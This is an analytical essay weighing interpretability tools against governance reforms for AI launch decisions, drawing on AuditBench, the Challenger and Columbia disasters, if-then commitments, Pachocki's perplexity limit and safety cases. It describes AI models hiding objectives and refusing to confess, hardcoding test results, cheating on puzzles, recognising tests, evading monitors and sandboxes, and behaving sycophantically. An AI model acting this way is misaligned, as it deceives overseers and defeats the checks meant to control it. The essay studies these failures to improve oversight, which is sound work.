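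Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The experimenters compared black-box access, which only lets a team send the model text and read its replies, with white-box access, which also lets the team inspect the model's internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Amodei, who seems to be describing the same exercise, says that several teams succeeded and that some used interpretability tools productively. This is encouraging, but four teams are too few to show how much the tools contributed, and people who already know the answer cannot repeat the exercise.

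Gurnee and colleagues later examined the same model with the Jacobian lens. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even when the prompt was a simple multiplication, and they never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. But the researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out of a list of mostly words like "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

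*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start over as often as needed. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russian interests and opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was correct.

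With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator found the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time. Its best tool raised this to 58% without looking inside the model. With this tool, a helper model wrote a wide variety of text openings and the target model continued them. The next two best tools also used only text. White-box tools, which look inside the model, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession.

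The problem was often how the investigator used the evidence. One model, like the coding assistant that rewrites its tests, had a hidden behaviour. When it could not solve a problem, it wrote the expected test results directly into its program and presented this as a solution. A sparse autoencoder surfaced features related to the format of programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed it. In other cases the clue was enough. On one model with a hidden opposition to AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the number of successful runs out of 16 from one to eight, though two of the text-only tools reached 15.

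Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models may be easier to audit than a model whose faults emerged on their own, and that more capable investigators may make better use of the tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that investigators with natural language autoencoders, a white-box method, outperformed the alternatives on a different benchmark, but that benchmark concerns a single deliberately misaligned model. *AuditBench* is broader, and it gives developers little reason to expect white-box tools to find more hidden faults than well-designed conversation does. One exception is an earlier experiment, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

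### How much reliability to expect

In 2025, Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei was willing to bet that it would become a dependable diagnostic tool within five to ten years. Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once held a similar view. His 2025 personal essay, *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, explains why he gave it up.

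The usual argument is that a clever deceiver can fake its behaviour but would struggle to fake its internal computations. Nanda replies that this holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, whose tools make errors even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Proving that a model is not deceptive is especially hard, because researchers who understood 99% of it and found no deception still could not rule out deception in the remaining 1%. A commenter on the essay adds that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model that they set out to explain. Nanda first read Amodei as claiming that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception, but later corrected this because Amodei's claim is weaker.

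Nanda still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several, because it may catch what other methods miss. Two checks that each detect 80% of dangers will together detect 96% if their misses are independent, but only 80% if they miss the same ones. A mediocre probe can therefore add more than a second good behavioural test if it misses different dangers, although adding either also brings more false alarms. This is a good argument for spending something on interpretability but a weaker one for spending on it first, and in 2025 Nanda thought that reading a model's written reasoning probably offered easier gains.

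That preference is now harder to justify. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, d will fall at companies that rely on written reasoning, even if they change nothing else. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that auditing was becoming very hard and would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability.

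Researchers' ambitions have meanwhile become more modest. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to work it could test on practical tasks. He told 80,000 Hours that he was "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective. Anthropic's team kept the larger goal for longer, but Lindsey says that over the past year it too has turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, such as monitoring for unspoken misbehaviour and investigating incidents. Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher, is more optimistic. He claimed in October 2026 that almost an entire network is interpretable if one looks closely enough, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile*, a Romanian news report. If other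 researchers confirm this, the case for large investments will look much stronger, but a news report of one researcher's claim is weak evidence.

Developers can also make an interpretability tool less reliable by training on its results. Amodei compares interpretability to a hidden exam. If a company uses the results to train the model, the model may learn to pass the exam without becoming any safer, so he advises against doing this with production models, and against consulting the results too often during a single training run. In November 2026 the start-up Goodfire used a probe in training. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes how Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers that they were not supposed to open. Under ordinary training, the models learned to open the file almost every time. The company says that penalizing them when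 the probe detected cheating made them cheat much less often. The models were about 1/300th the size of the leading ones, and the result doesn't show how far a launch committee could trust the same probe afterwards. A company that trains on one probe would need a second probe that it keeps out of training.

### Who can act on a finding

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability researchers have judged their work by the insight it gives, and should also judge it by what people do with that insight. They define an action as a decision that someone would not have taken without the finding, and that serves some purpose beyond interpretability itself. They judge research by how precisely it specifies an action and by whether anyone has shown that the action works. Much of the field does poorly on both. At a 2025 workshop on actionable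 interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough. Other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas, and seldom as the reason for changing how they train or evaluate models.

Orgad and colleagues want to keep interpretability research but change its incentives. They think behavioural tests can reveal a failure without explaining it, and that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability. They advise researchers to name the person who will use a finding, specify the decision it should inform, and compare the method with simpler alternatives. For a launch committee, that might mean a probe with a published false-alarm rate and a recommended response, rather than a map of 30 million features.

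It is also uncertain whether a committee would find internal evidence more persuasive than behaviour. One commenter on Nanda's essay doubts that anyone could convince others that a model is deceptive without behavioural evidence. Another replies that most people would be alarmed by traces of bioengineering inside a model that is supposed to be writing a cake recipe. Both could be right, since a strange internal reading is a good reason to investigate, but an executive under pressure to launch can fairly ask what the model has done. The most persuasive evidence is probably a record of the model misbehaving, together with an explanation of why it did. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team now puts much of its effort into such explanations.

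The claim that tools spread more easily than reforms is about half right. Google DeepMind publishes its tools, and Axios reports that every leading developer now has a team studying its own models. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues published their code, and Sheshadri and colleagues published their models and investigator. But most of these methods require access to a model's weights and activations, and Orgad and colleagues note that companies usually keep those of their most powerful models private. A regulator or a university can download the tools and practise on open models, but it needs the developer's permission or a law that grants access to use them on an unreleased frontier model.

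## The case for reforming authority and accountability first

Some people would reform authority and accountability first because they doubt that weak evidence is the main reason companies release models despite safety warnings. The executives who make the decision gain revenue, investment and a lead over rivals, while much of the harm from a dangerous model falls on people outside the company. More convincing evidence would not change those interests, so supporters of this view expect executives to mostly discount findings from new interpretability tools as well.

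Take again the company that earns 1 from a safe launch and loses 2 in a disaster, which costs outsiders another 8. If q is the probability that the model is dangerous, launching is worth

(1 − q)·1 − q·2 = 1 − 3q

to the company, which is positive whenever q is below 33%. With the outsiders' losses included, launching is worth 1 − 11q, which is positive only when q is below 9%. Anywhere between those figures, the company launches knowing the odds. An instrument that raised its estimate of the danger from 12% to 30% would change nothing, whereas a law that made it pay for outsiders' losses would stop the launch at either estimate. (Users may also gain from a safe launch, in which case the 9% threshold is too strict.)

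The argument loses its force when the evidence is very good. If an instrument raises the estimate above 33%, even a selfish company will stop, and if it lowers the estimate below 9%, there is no reason to stop. Incentives matter most when the evidence stays ambiguous, as when the launch committee has only a few testers' unease to go on.

### When safety research helps the reckless

Some advocates of governance go further and argue that technical safety research can increase the danger. Suppose two developers are equally capable, and researchers publish a new check that takes a month of work each year. Without a law requiring the check, only the careful developer adopts it. The other developer takes the lead and extends it by a month or more each year, because better models attract investment and help to build their successors. Reassuring research can also do harm directly, as when a clean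 test result led the company in the earlier example to launch.

The argument about falling behind depends on the assumption that safety work slows developers down. Some of it does, but a simple probe takes little computing power to run, and even a reckless developer has reason to adopt anything that makes its product more reliable. Carelessness can also slow a developer down, as when OpenAI slowed its most advanced training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. And a regulator can require every developer to run a check only if researchers have already invented it. The argument is a good reason to favour checks that need little time or computing power and to campaign for laws that make the more demanding ones compulsory, but a poor reason to stop developing the demanding ones.

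### The night before Challenger

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 after managers overruled the engineers who best understood the danger. Morton Thiokol, a contractor for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, built the two solid-fuel boosters that helped lift the shuttle. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

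The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later reconstructed the decision from testimony. On 27 January, forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning's launch, and that evening Thiokol's engineers presented their concerns to NASA by telephone. The coldest O-rings on any previous flight had been 53°F (12°C), and on that flight gas had escaped past the first ring and blackened the grease between the two. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching until the O-rings were at least 53°F.

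NASA's managers asked for numbers. Boisjoly said he could not quantify his concern and had been trying since October to get data on how well the rings sprang back. Someone pointed out that gas had also escaped on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, thought Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, one that might keep the shuttle on the ground until April.

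Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they realized nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision, and Thiokol told NASA it now recommended launching. Lund later explained, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and said they had been unable to. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that they could not have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held.

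Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay. The managers told him it was not his concern and that they would pass on his views in an advisory capacity. Late that night, Mulloy spoke to the shuttle program's manager about the ships that would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the argument with Thiokol, which he considered settled at his level. The program manager, the launch director and two other senior officials all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew members.

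The warning was weak because Boisjoly lacked measurements. Thiokol's managers overrode it, and NASA's managers then failed to escalate it. Supporters of better instruments can fairly say that data on cold O-rings might have settled the argument, but under NASA's normal practice the engineers would not have needed that data to stop the launch. Boisjoly testified that flight reviews usually required proof that a launch was safe, while this one required proof that it was unsafe. The side with the burden of proof usually loses when the evidence is ambiguous, and that evening the burden shifted to the engineers without anyone announcing it.

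### How damage became normal

The O-rings had a long history of trouble. A 1977 test showed that the joints opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that they would close. The Presidential Commission found that engineers at Marshall objected in writing in 1978 and 1979, and that the first memo warned of "catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had burned part of an O-ring, which neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected. As more damage appeared, both organizations raised the amount they considered acceptable.

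According to the Presidential Commission, more than half of the missions from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, had damaged O-rings or escaping gas in the main booster joints. In 1985, inspectors found that an O-ring in another joint had eroded by 0.171 inches, when engineers had expected at most 0.070. Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row.

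A reassuring safety check probably made the damage worse. Technicians tested each joint for leaks by pressurizing it, and had raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure sometimes blew holes in the protective putty, which gave hot gas a path to the O-rings. Managers nevertheless presented it to NASA's head of space flight as a remedy for the erosion.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance the normalization of deviance. People notice a departure from what they expected, find a reason to tolerate it, and come to regard it as normal when nothing terrible happens. In *System Effects*, she explains why the warning signs at NASA didn't seem alarming at the time. A flight with little or no damage often followed a bad one, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. They dismissed some incidents as too unusual to happen again, and others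 were so frequent that the shuttle seemed to be working as predicted. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it launched one model with a slightly worrying test result, saw no harm, and accepted the same result for the next.

Vaughan adds two reasons why nobody interrupted the process. NASA's annual funding depended partly on keeping to schedule, so managers were reluctant to delay flights to study an ambiguous problem. Senior officials and safety staff also relied on information from the project teams whose work they were supposed to check. She calls this structural secrecy, because the organization's structure concealed how serious the problem was even though nobody intended this.

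Vaughan's account complicates the argument from incentives. NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, and its managers seem to have believed the O-rings were safe enough. The threat of punishment does little to restrain people who see no danger, but better analysis might. Marshall's head of quality told the commission that the trend "jumps off the page" once someone assembles the data, which nobody had done. Incentives still matter in her account, because schedule pressure affects which anomalies people have time to investigate.

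### Columbia and the limits of reform

NASA made many changes after Challenger. It created a safety office at headquarters, began recording all anomalies, and opened every stage of the launch reviews to engineers who had previously attended only the early ones. Astronauts took part in the final review and signed the authorization to launch. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, and managers had come to accept it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that NASA had returned to several of its old practices, including inadequate concern about anomalies, a silent safety program and schedule pressure. Anyone who wants to reform AI companies has to explain why their reforms would last longer than NASA's.

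One answer is that NASA never fully carried out the most important reform. The commission recommended giving the new safety office direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but withheld that authority, and each space center kept its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director. Vaughan notes that these staff also depended on the activities they oversaw for funding. Meanwhile, the shuttle program lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, and NASA handed some safety oversight to contractors. The Columbia accident is therefore weak evidence that stop authority fails, though it strongly suggests that an organization reforming itself may leave that authority out.

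The accident rate fell from one in 25 flights to one in 88, but two accidents are too few to show that the management reforms helped, and NASA had also redesigned the faulty joint. The Columbia investigation doesn't independently confirm Vaughan's theory either, because she worked on the board's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), wrote most of the chapter that compares the two disasters.

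Pressure doesn't make disaster inevitable. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) compares NASA with American air traffic control, which also had tight schedules and too little money but stayed safe. The comparison is only partly encouraging for AI, because controllers handle standardized aircraft under detailed rules, while a new AI model is more like the shuttle, which was experimental.

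### Changing who can stop a launch

If a company gives a safety officer a veto, two people have to agree to a launch. If the chief executive acts on 20% of true warnings and the officer independently acts on 50%, the company will act on 60%. It will also stop for more false alarms. If the officer defers to the chief executive, the figure falls to 20%. Thiokol effectively had a veto over Challenger, since Hardy said he would not launch against its advice. It gave up that veto within half an hour, and the commission concluded that it did so to accommodate a major customer. A safety officer needs to be able to say no without losing their job or budget, so the chief executive should not control either.

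An independent review board removes a different conflict of interest, because its members have no product to launch, but they may still depend on the product team for information. NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four levels and encouraged people to challenge one another, yet Vaughan found that it kept approving flights with damaged O-rings because reviewers relied on the project teams' analysis. NASA's chief engineer, responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20, of whom one spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality and another spent a tenth. An outside safety panel was more independent but inspected too rarely. An AI company's review board would need its own testers, with enough access and time to run tests the product team had not suggested.

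If those who want to launch must prove that it is safe, unclear evidence is a reason not to launch. NASA's reviews already worked this way in principle, but Lund didn't notice that the burden of proof had reversed until days after the meeting. A written limit is harder to reverse in one evening, and the launch director testified that he would not have launched Challenger if he had known of a 53°F limit. But people may ignore dangers that the written rules leave out. On the morning of the launch, an inspection crew measured about 8°F (−13°C) near the bottom of the right-hand booster, the one that failed. The crew didn't report it because no launch rule covered surface temperatures. A company may also weaken its standard of proof if it finds that no model can meet it.

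Recorded dissent would have helped Marshall's director, William Lucas. He saw a fax recommending the launch, signed by one Thiokol manager, and believed NASA and Thiokol were unanimous. He testified that he would have objected if he had known almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. At the end of the telephone meeting, a NASA manager had asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly said no one had polled him. Lucas would have learned more from a written statement by each engineer, but records can go unread, as the Marshall engineers' memos of the late 1970s apparently did. Someone with authority should therefore have to answer each objection before the launch. Even then, employees who expect a court to read their words may object to everything to protect themselves, or write nothing.

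A direct line to the board of directors bypasses managers who, like Mulloy, consider a problem settled at their own level. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, proposes a formal version in *Three Lines of Defense against Risks from AI* (2023). In this model, which is common in other industries, the teams that build and sell a product manage its risks day to day. Risk and compliance specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether the arrangement works. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett argues that the auditors should be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. They could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. Their job would be to tell directors when the company's risk management is failing, so they would not normally veto a launch.

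Schuett warns that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors can recognize bad practice. His case rests mainly on experience in other industries. Directors may also share the chief executive's incentives, since they answer to investors who gain from successful launches. A direct line to the board changes who hears a warning, but it doesn't make the company bear more of the harm. The other internal remedies have the same limitation, and a company that adopts them voluntarily can usually withdraw them, so many reformers also want laws and outside auditors.

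### Safety staff inside AI companies

Research on AI companies offers encouraging evidence that safety roles have grown, but little evidence about how much power they have. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI systems or try to make them fairer, safer or easier to understand. In the early studies, much of this work depended on individual volunteers. Some companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases. Studies since 2023 describe more specialist jobs and regular testing, and some employees now have performance targets that include documentation.

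Support for these employees remains uneven. In finance, hiring and health care, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Employees also worried that documentation would become a compliance exercise. Deng and colleagues found that being aware of a problem does not always change what people prioritize at work, and attribute this partly to the organizations that employ them.

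Most of the research consists of interviews, and only two of the 161 papers included controlled experiments. The research is good evidence that companies have created these jobs, but poor evidence of whether the people in them can stop a launch. There is one hint that outside rules affect what staff consider important. Practitioners ranked privacy first in all four surveys that compared different concerns, and Deng and colleagues link this to privacy regulation. The importance practitioners gave to fairness and transparency varied between surveys.

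## The case for tying commitments to what can be measured

A safety officer with a veto still has to know when to use it, and a probe that detects deception changes little at a company that hasn't decided what to do about a deceptive model. Some people therefore want additional researchers and funding to go toward commitments that tie actions to measurements.

One argument for this view is that an extra warning is worth more at a company that will act on it. The timing of a commitment also matters. If NASA and Thiokol had agreed on a temperature limit the previous summer, Mulloy could not have complained about a new rule on the eve of a launch.

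### The parts of an if-then commitment

An if-then commitment is a promise that "if we find this, we will do that". It needs an indicator, a threshold, an action, someone to verify the measurement, and a condition for resuming work. For the coding assistant that rewrites tests, the indicator could be the share of sessions in which it does so, and the company would postpone the launch if that share exceeded 1%. A team that doesn't report to the head of the product would choose the coding problems and count the cases. Work towards the launch could resume after the repaired model had completed about 3,000 sessions without a case, which would give the company 95% confidence that the true rate was below one in 1,000.

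The engineer in the earlier example found 60 cases in 2,000 sessions, or 3%, so this rule would stop the launch without her having to persuade the executive. Each part of the rule matters. If the product team did the counting, it could pick easy problems that the model can solve without cheating. If the rule didn't specify when the launch could resume, the company could end the delay as soon as a rival released something.

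Developers' safety policies already contain commitments like this, but verification is a weak point. In one comparison of three policies, METR found that all three only expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. The policies also concentrated on finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this criticism in September 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, and said the industry now needed new tools for developing and testing models safely.

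### Pachocki's limit

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits on AI development in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay dated 22 November 2026. Developers would commit not to cross these limits, defined by perplexity and other measurements, until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

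Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to each actual next token in a text it had not trained on. A lower score means better predictions, and a score of zero would mean the model predicted every token with certainty.

Pachocki gives the following scores for OpenAI's models. The third column converts each score into a typical probability (a geometric mean), assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens.

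| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Capabilities that Pachocki links to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive written reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | 45% or more | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model given open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
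| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Most safety tests check for a particular ability, so somebody has to think of it first. Pachocki prefers perplexity because new abilities have tended to appear as it fell, including ones that nobody predicted. Ordinary benchmarks also become less informative over time, but he expects progress on prediction to remain informative even if AI systems take over much of their own development. He thinks AI could produce many rapid advances in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, as early as 2027. He doubts monitoring will improve fast enough to keep up, and expects the next models to be harder to audit and better at recognizing when they are being tested.

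As an if-then commitment, the proposal is incomplete. It has an indicator and an action, but it gives only an example of when developers could resume and doesn't say who would verify the scores. PYMNTS points out that Pachocki set no first limit or date. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) adds that neither his essay nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions any other developer agreeing. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the general idea eight days later. They conceded that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

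### What perplexity leaves out

Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies, because developers train and test on different data. Microsoft's AI chief makes the same objection, according to PYMNTS. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. If the values of −ln(p) for a 100-token passage add up to 80, the model scores 0.80. If another company's longer tokens divide the same passage into 80 pieces, a model that predicts the passage equally well overall scores 1.00, which looks worse than GPT-3.5. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, but not the difference in data. OpenAI measured its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, as InfoCom notes. An independent evaluator could address this by keeping a private collection of text and running every developer's model on it.

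Perplexity also doesn't reflect most progress made after pretraining. Pachocki's example is chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes a model much more capable without lowering its score. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed GPT-5.2, a far more capable model. This is a serious weakness in a limit based on perplexity alone, and a good reason for Pachocki to include other measurements.

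A score also doesn't correspond to any particular task or danger. Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If so, nobody can say with much confidence whether the first limit should be 0.75 or 0.70. Pachocki adds that the lowest achievable score is unknown, and that small improvements near it will bring larger gains in intelligence. Evenly spaced limits would then permit increasingly large jumps in ability.

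The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the recent shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but says OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. He still finds the perplexity metric highly useful, and argues that comparing models within one company matters most at first. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural metric for setting limits. Mowshowitz's and Cotra's support makes most sense if perplexity determines when a model needs closer scrutiny, with its safety then judged on other evidence.

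The milestone for monitoring may be harder to define than the limit. OpenAI says it measures monitorability during training and before deployment. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A shared limit would need a test based on this measurement that other developers could run and that a model could fail. Interpretability researchers could help build one, particularly for models that leave things out of their written reasoning. The limit would also give companies a commercial reason to pay for this research, since they could not build more capable models until the research succeeded.

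### Making the developer prove it

A developer that reaches a limit needs a way to show that it can safely continue. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, as NASA's flight reviews do in principle, so a gap in the developer's argument is enough to stop the work.

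In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) limit the argument to "a given context". A good argument for training a model inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, therefore does not justify releasing it to the public. The guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 apply only to reinforcement learning. They call for evidence about three layers of protection: training that discourages misbehaviour, containment that limits what the model can reach, and monitoring that detects what goes wrong.

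Suppose a model tries to break out in one training run in ten, the sandbox fails to stop one attempt in 20, and the monitor misses one escape in five. If these failures are independent, multiplying the rates gives one undetected escape in every 1,000 runs. But a model clever enough to find a hole in the sandbox may also be good at evading the monitor. If the monitor missed every escape, the figure would be one in 200. A reviewer should therefore ask the developer for evidence that the layers fail independently, as well as for a test of each layer.

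OpenAI's guidelines include several of the internal reforms that advocates of governance want. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜, describes the procedure. Another member of the team looks for holes in the safety case, independently estimates the risk, and writes up both in a dissent that the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case in their performance review. Auditors get enough access to check the safety case's claims, and OpenAI must have a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

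The procedure also depends on measurements. Developers should track whether a model recognizes that it is being tested and set thresholds that block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Otherwise, a safety case based on good test behaviour would fail if the model had behaved well only because it recognized the tests.

But OpenAI writes the argument, chooses most of the evidence and employs the people with vetoes. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that no single level of management holds all the power. He wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would help a company avoid NASA's mistake of feeling reassured because damage had not yet caused a disaster. He calls the guidelines a good aspirational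 list, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

### When nobody answers an alarm

OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but the rule still relies on someone to pause the suspicious activity. The September guidelines add a step that automatically pauses the training run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. OpenAI was reportedly still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

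An automatic pause is a good remedy for unescalated warnings, because the run stops even if an engineer is asleep or assumes that a colleague is dealing with the alert. It does much less about overridden warnings. An engineer who acknowledges the alert and lets the run continue has satisfied the automatic rule, so the company depends on people following the 30-minute rule. A stricter version would keep the run paused until someone outside the training team had reviewed the evidence.

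This protection is expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring an activity adds about 20% to the computing power used, and says its stronger security requirements have caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research.

### How such rules can fail

A threshold gives developers a target. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's first version, warns that companies that treat safety requirements as boxes to tick can easily optimize for ticking them. Under Pachocki's limit, a developer could stop pretraining just short of the threshold and spend the rest of its budget on later training that perplexity doesn't capture. It could also make the model look weaker by testing it on unfamiliar text.

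Even a fair test is easy to game if the rule doesn't specify how often a developer may run it. Suppose the coding assistant is allowed to rewrite tests in at most 1% of sessions, and its true rate is 2%. In a test of 200 sessions, it would pass by luck about 24% of the time. A company that ran the test four times and reported the best result would pass about two times in three. With 2,000 sessions, the assistant would pass less than once in 1,000 attempts. The commitment therefore has to fix the sample size and require the company to report every attempt, so it depends on governance as much as on measurement.

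A company can also set a threshold so high that it never takes effect. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post about the framework's beta version, praised its structure but raised the concern that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching "Critical" in any category. If a threshold is published, outsiders can at least object to it before a launch depends on it.

When the detector is poor, mandatory stops force the company to obey false alarms it could otherwise ignore. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 agent sessions a day, one of which is a real attempt to escape, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Staff would face about 100 false alarms a day and at most one true one. If each false alarm paused a session for half an hour, the company would lose about 50 hours of work a day, and engineers would probably start acknowledging alerts without reading them. Automated investigators,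 which OpenAI uses, could make the rule workable. If they dismissed 99 of every 100 false flags, staff would see about one false alarm a day, though the investigators might sometimes dismiss the real attempt too.

A developer's response to a warning should match the quality of the evidence. A noisy detector can justify a short pause and an investigation, but cancelling a model should require stronger evidence, such as a repeated test or a record of what the model did. Developers therefore have a reason to make some commitments before they have a perfect detector.

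Waiting is dangerous because a company can always say that the science is not ready. How much this matters depends on how the commitment treats missing evidence. If a company promises to stop when a test finds deception, it can carry on while no good test exists. Under Pachocki's proposal, the lack of a good monitor would hold development back. That design is safer, but only once developers agree on a number. They could spend years arguing about how to compare their scores while their models pass any limit worth setting. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic prefers capability tests but has not named a concrete alternative metric.

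A deadline would reduce this risk. Developers could adopt a crude limit now, such as a fixed maximum improvement over each company's own latest model, and replace it when they agree on something better. The crude limit would stop some safe models and miss some dangerous ones. But according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI has already paused training at what it calls a real competitive cost, without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. If every developer kept to the limit under pressure, it would at least spread that cost.

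## Were the warnings missing, weak or overridden?

The argument for putting governance first rests on the assumption that companies mostly fail by not acting on warnings they already have. Five cases test that assumption. The useful details in each are who knew what, when, and what they decided. Four of the five involve OpenAI, so they are better evidence about that company than about the industry.

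### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing its GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was too eager to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. In one example from Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and the chatbot congratulated the user for speaking the truth. Staff changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

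OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the launch. Its researchers were also working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't part of the launch process. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and some had a vague feeling that the model was slightly off. The decision-makers discussed whether to withhold the update based on these impressions alone, even though the automated evaluations looked good and trial users liked the model. They launched it, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

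The warning was therefore weak and overridden. It was also incomplete, because the testers had noticed that something was wrong but had not identified what.

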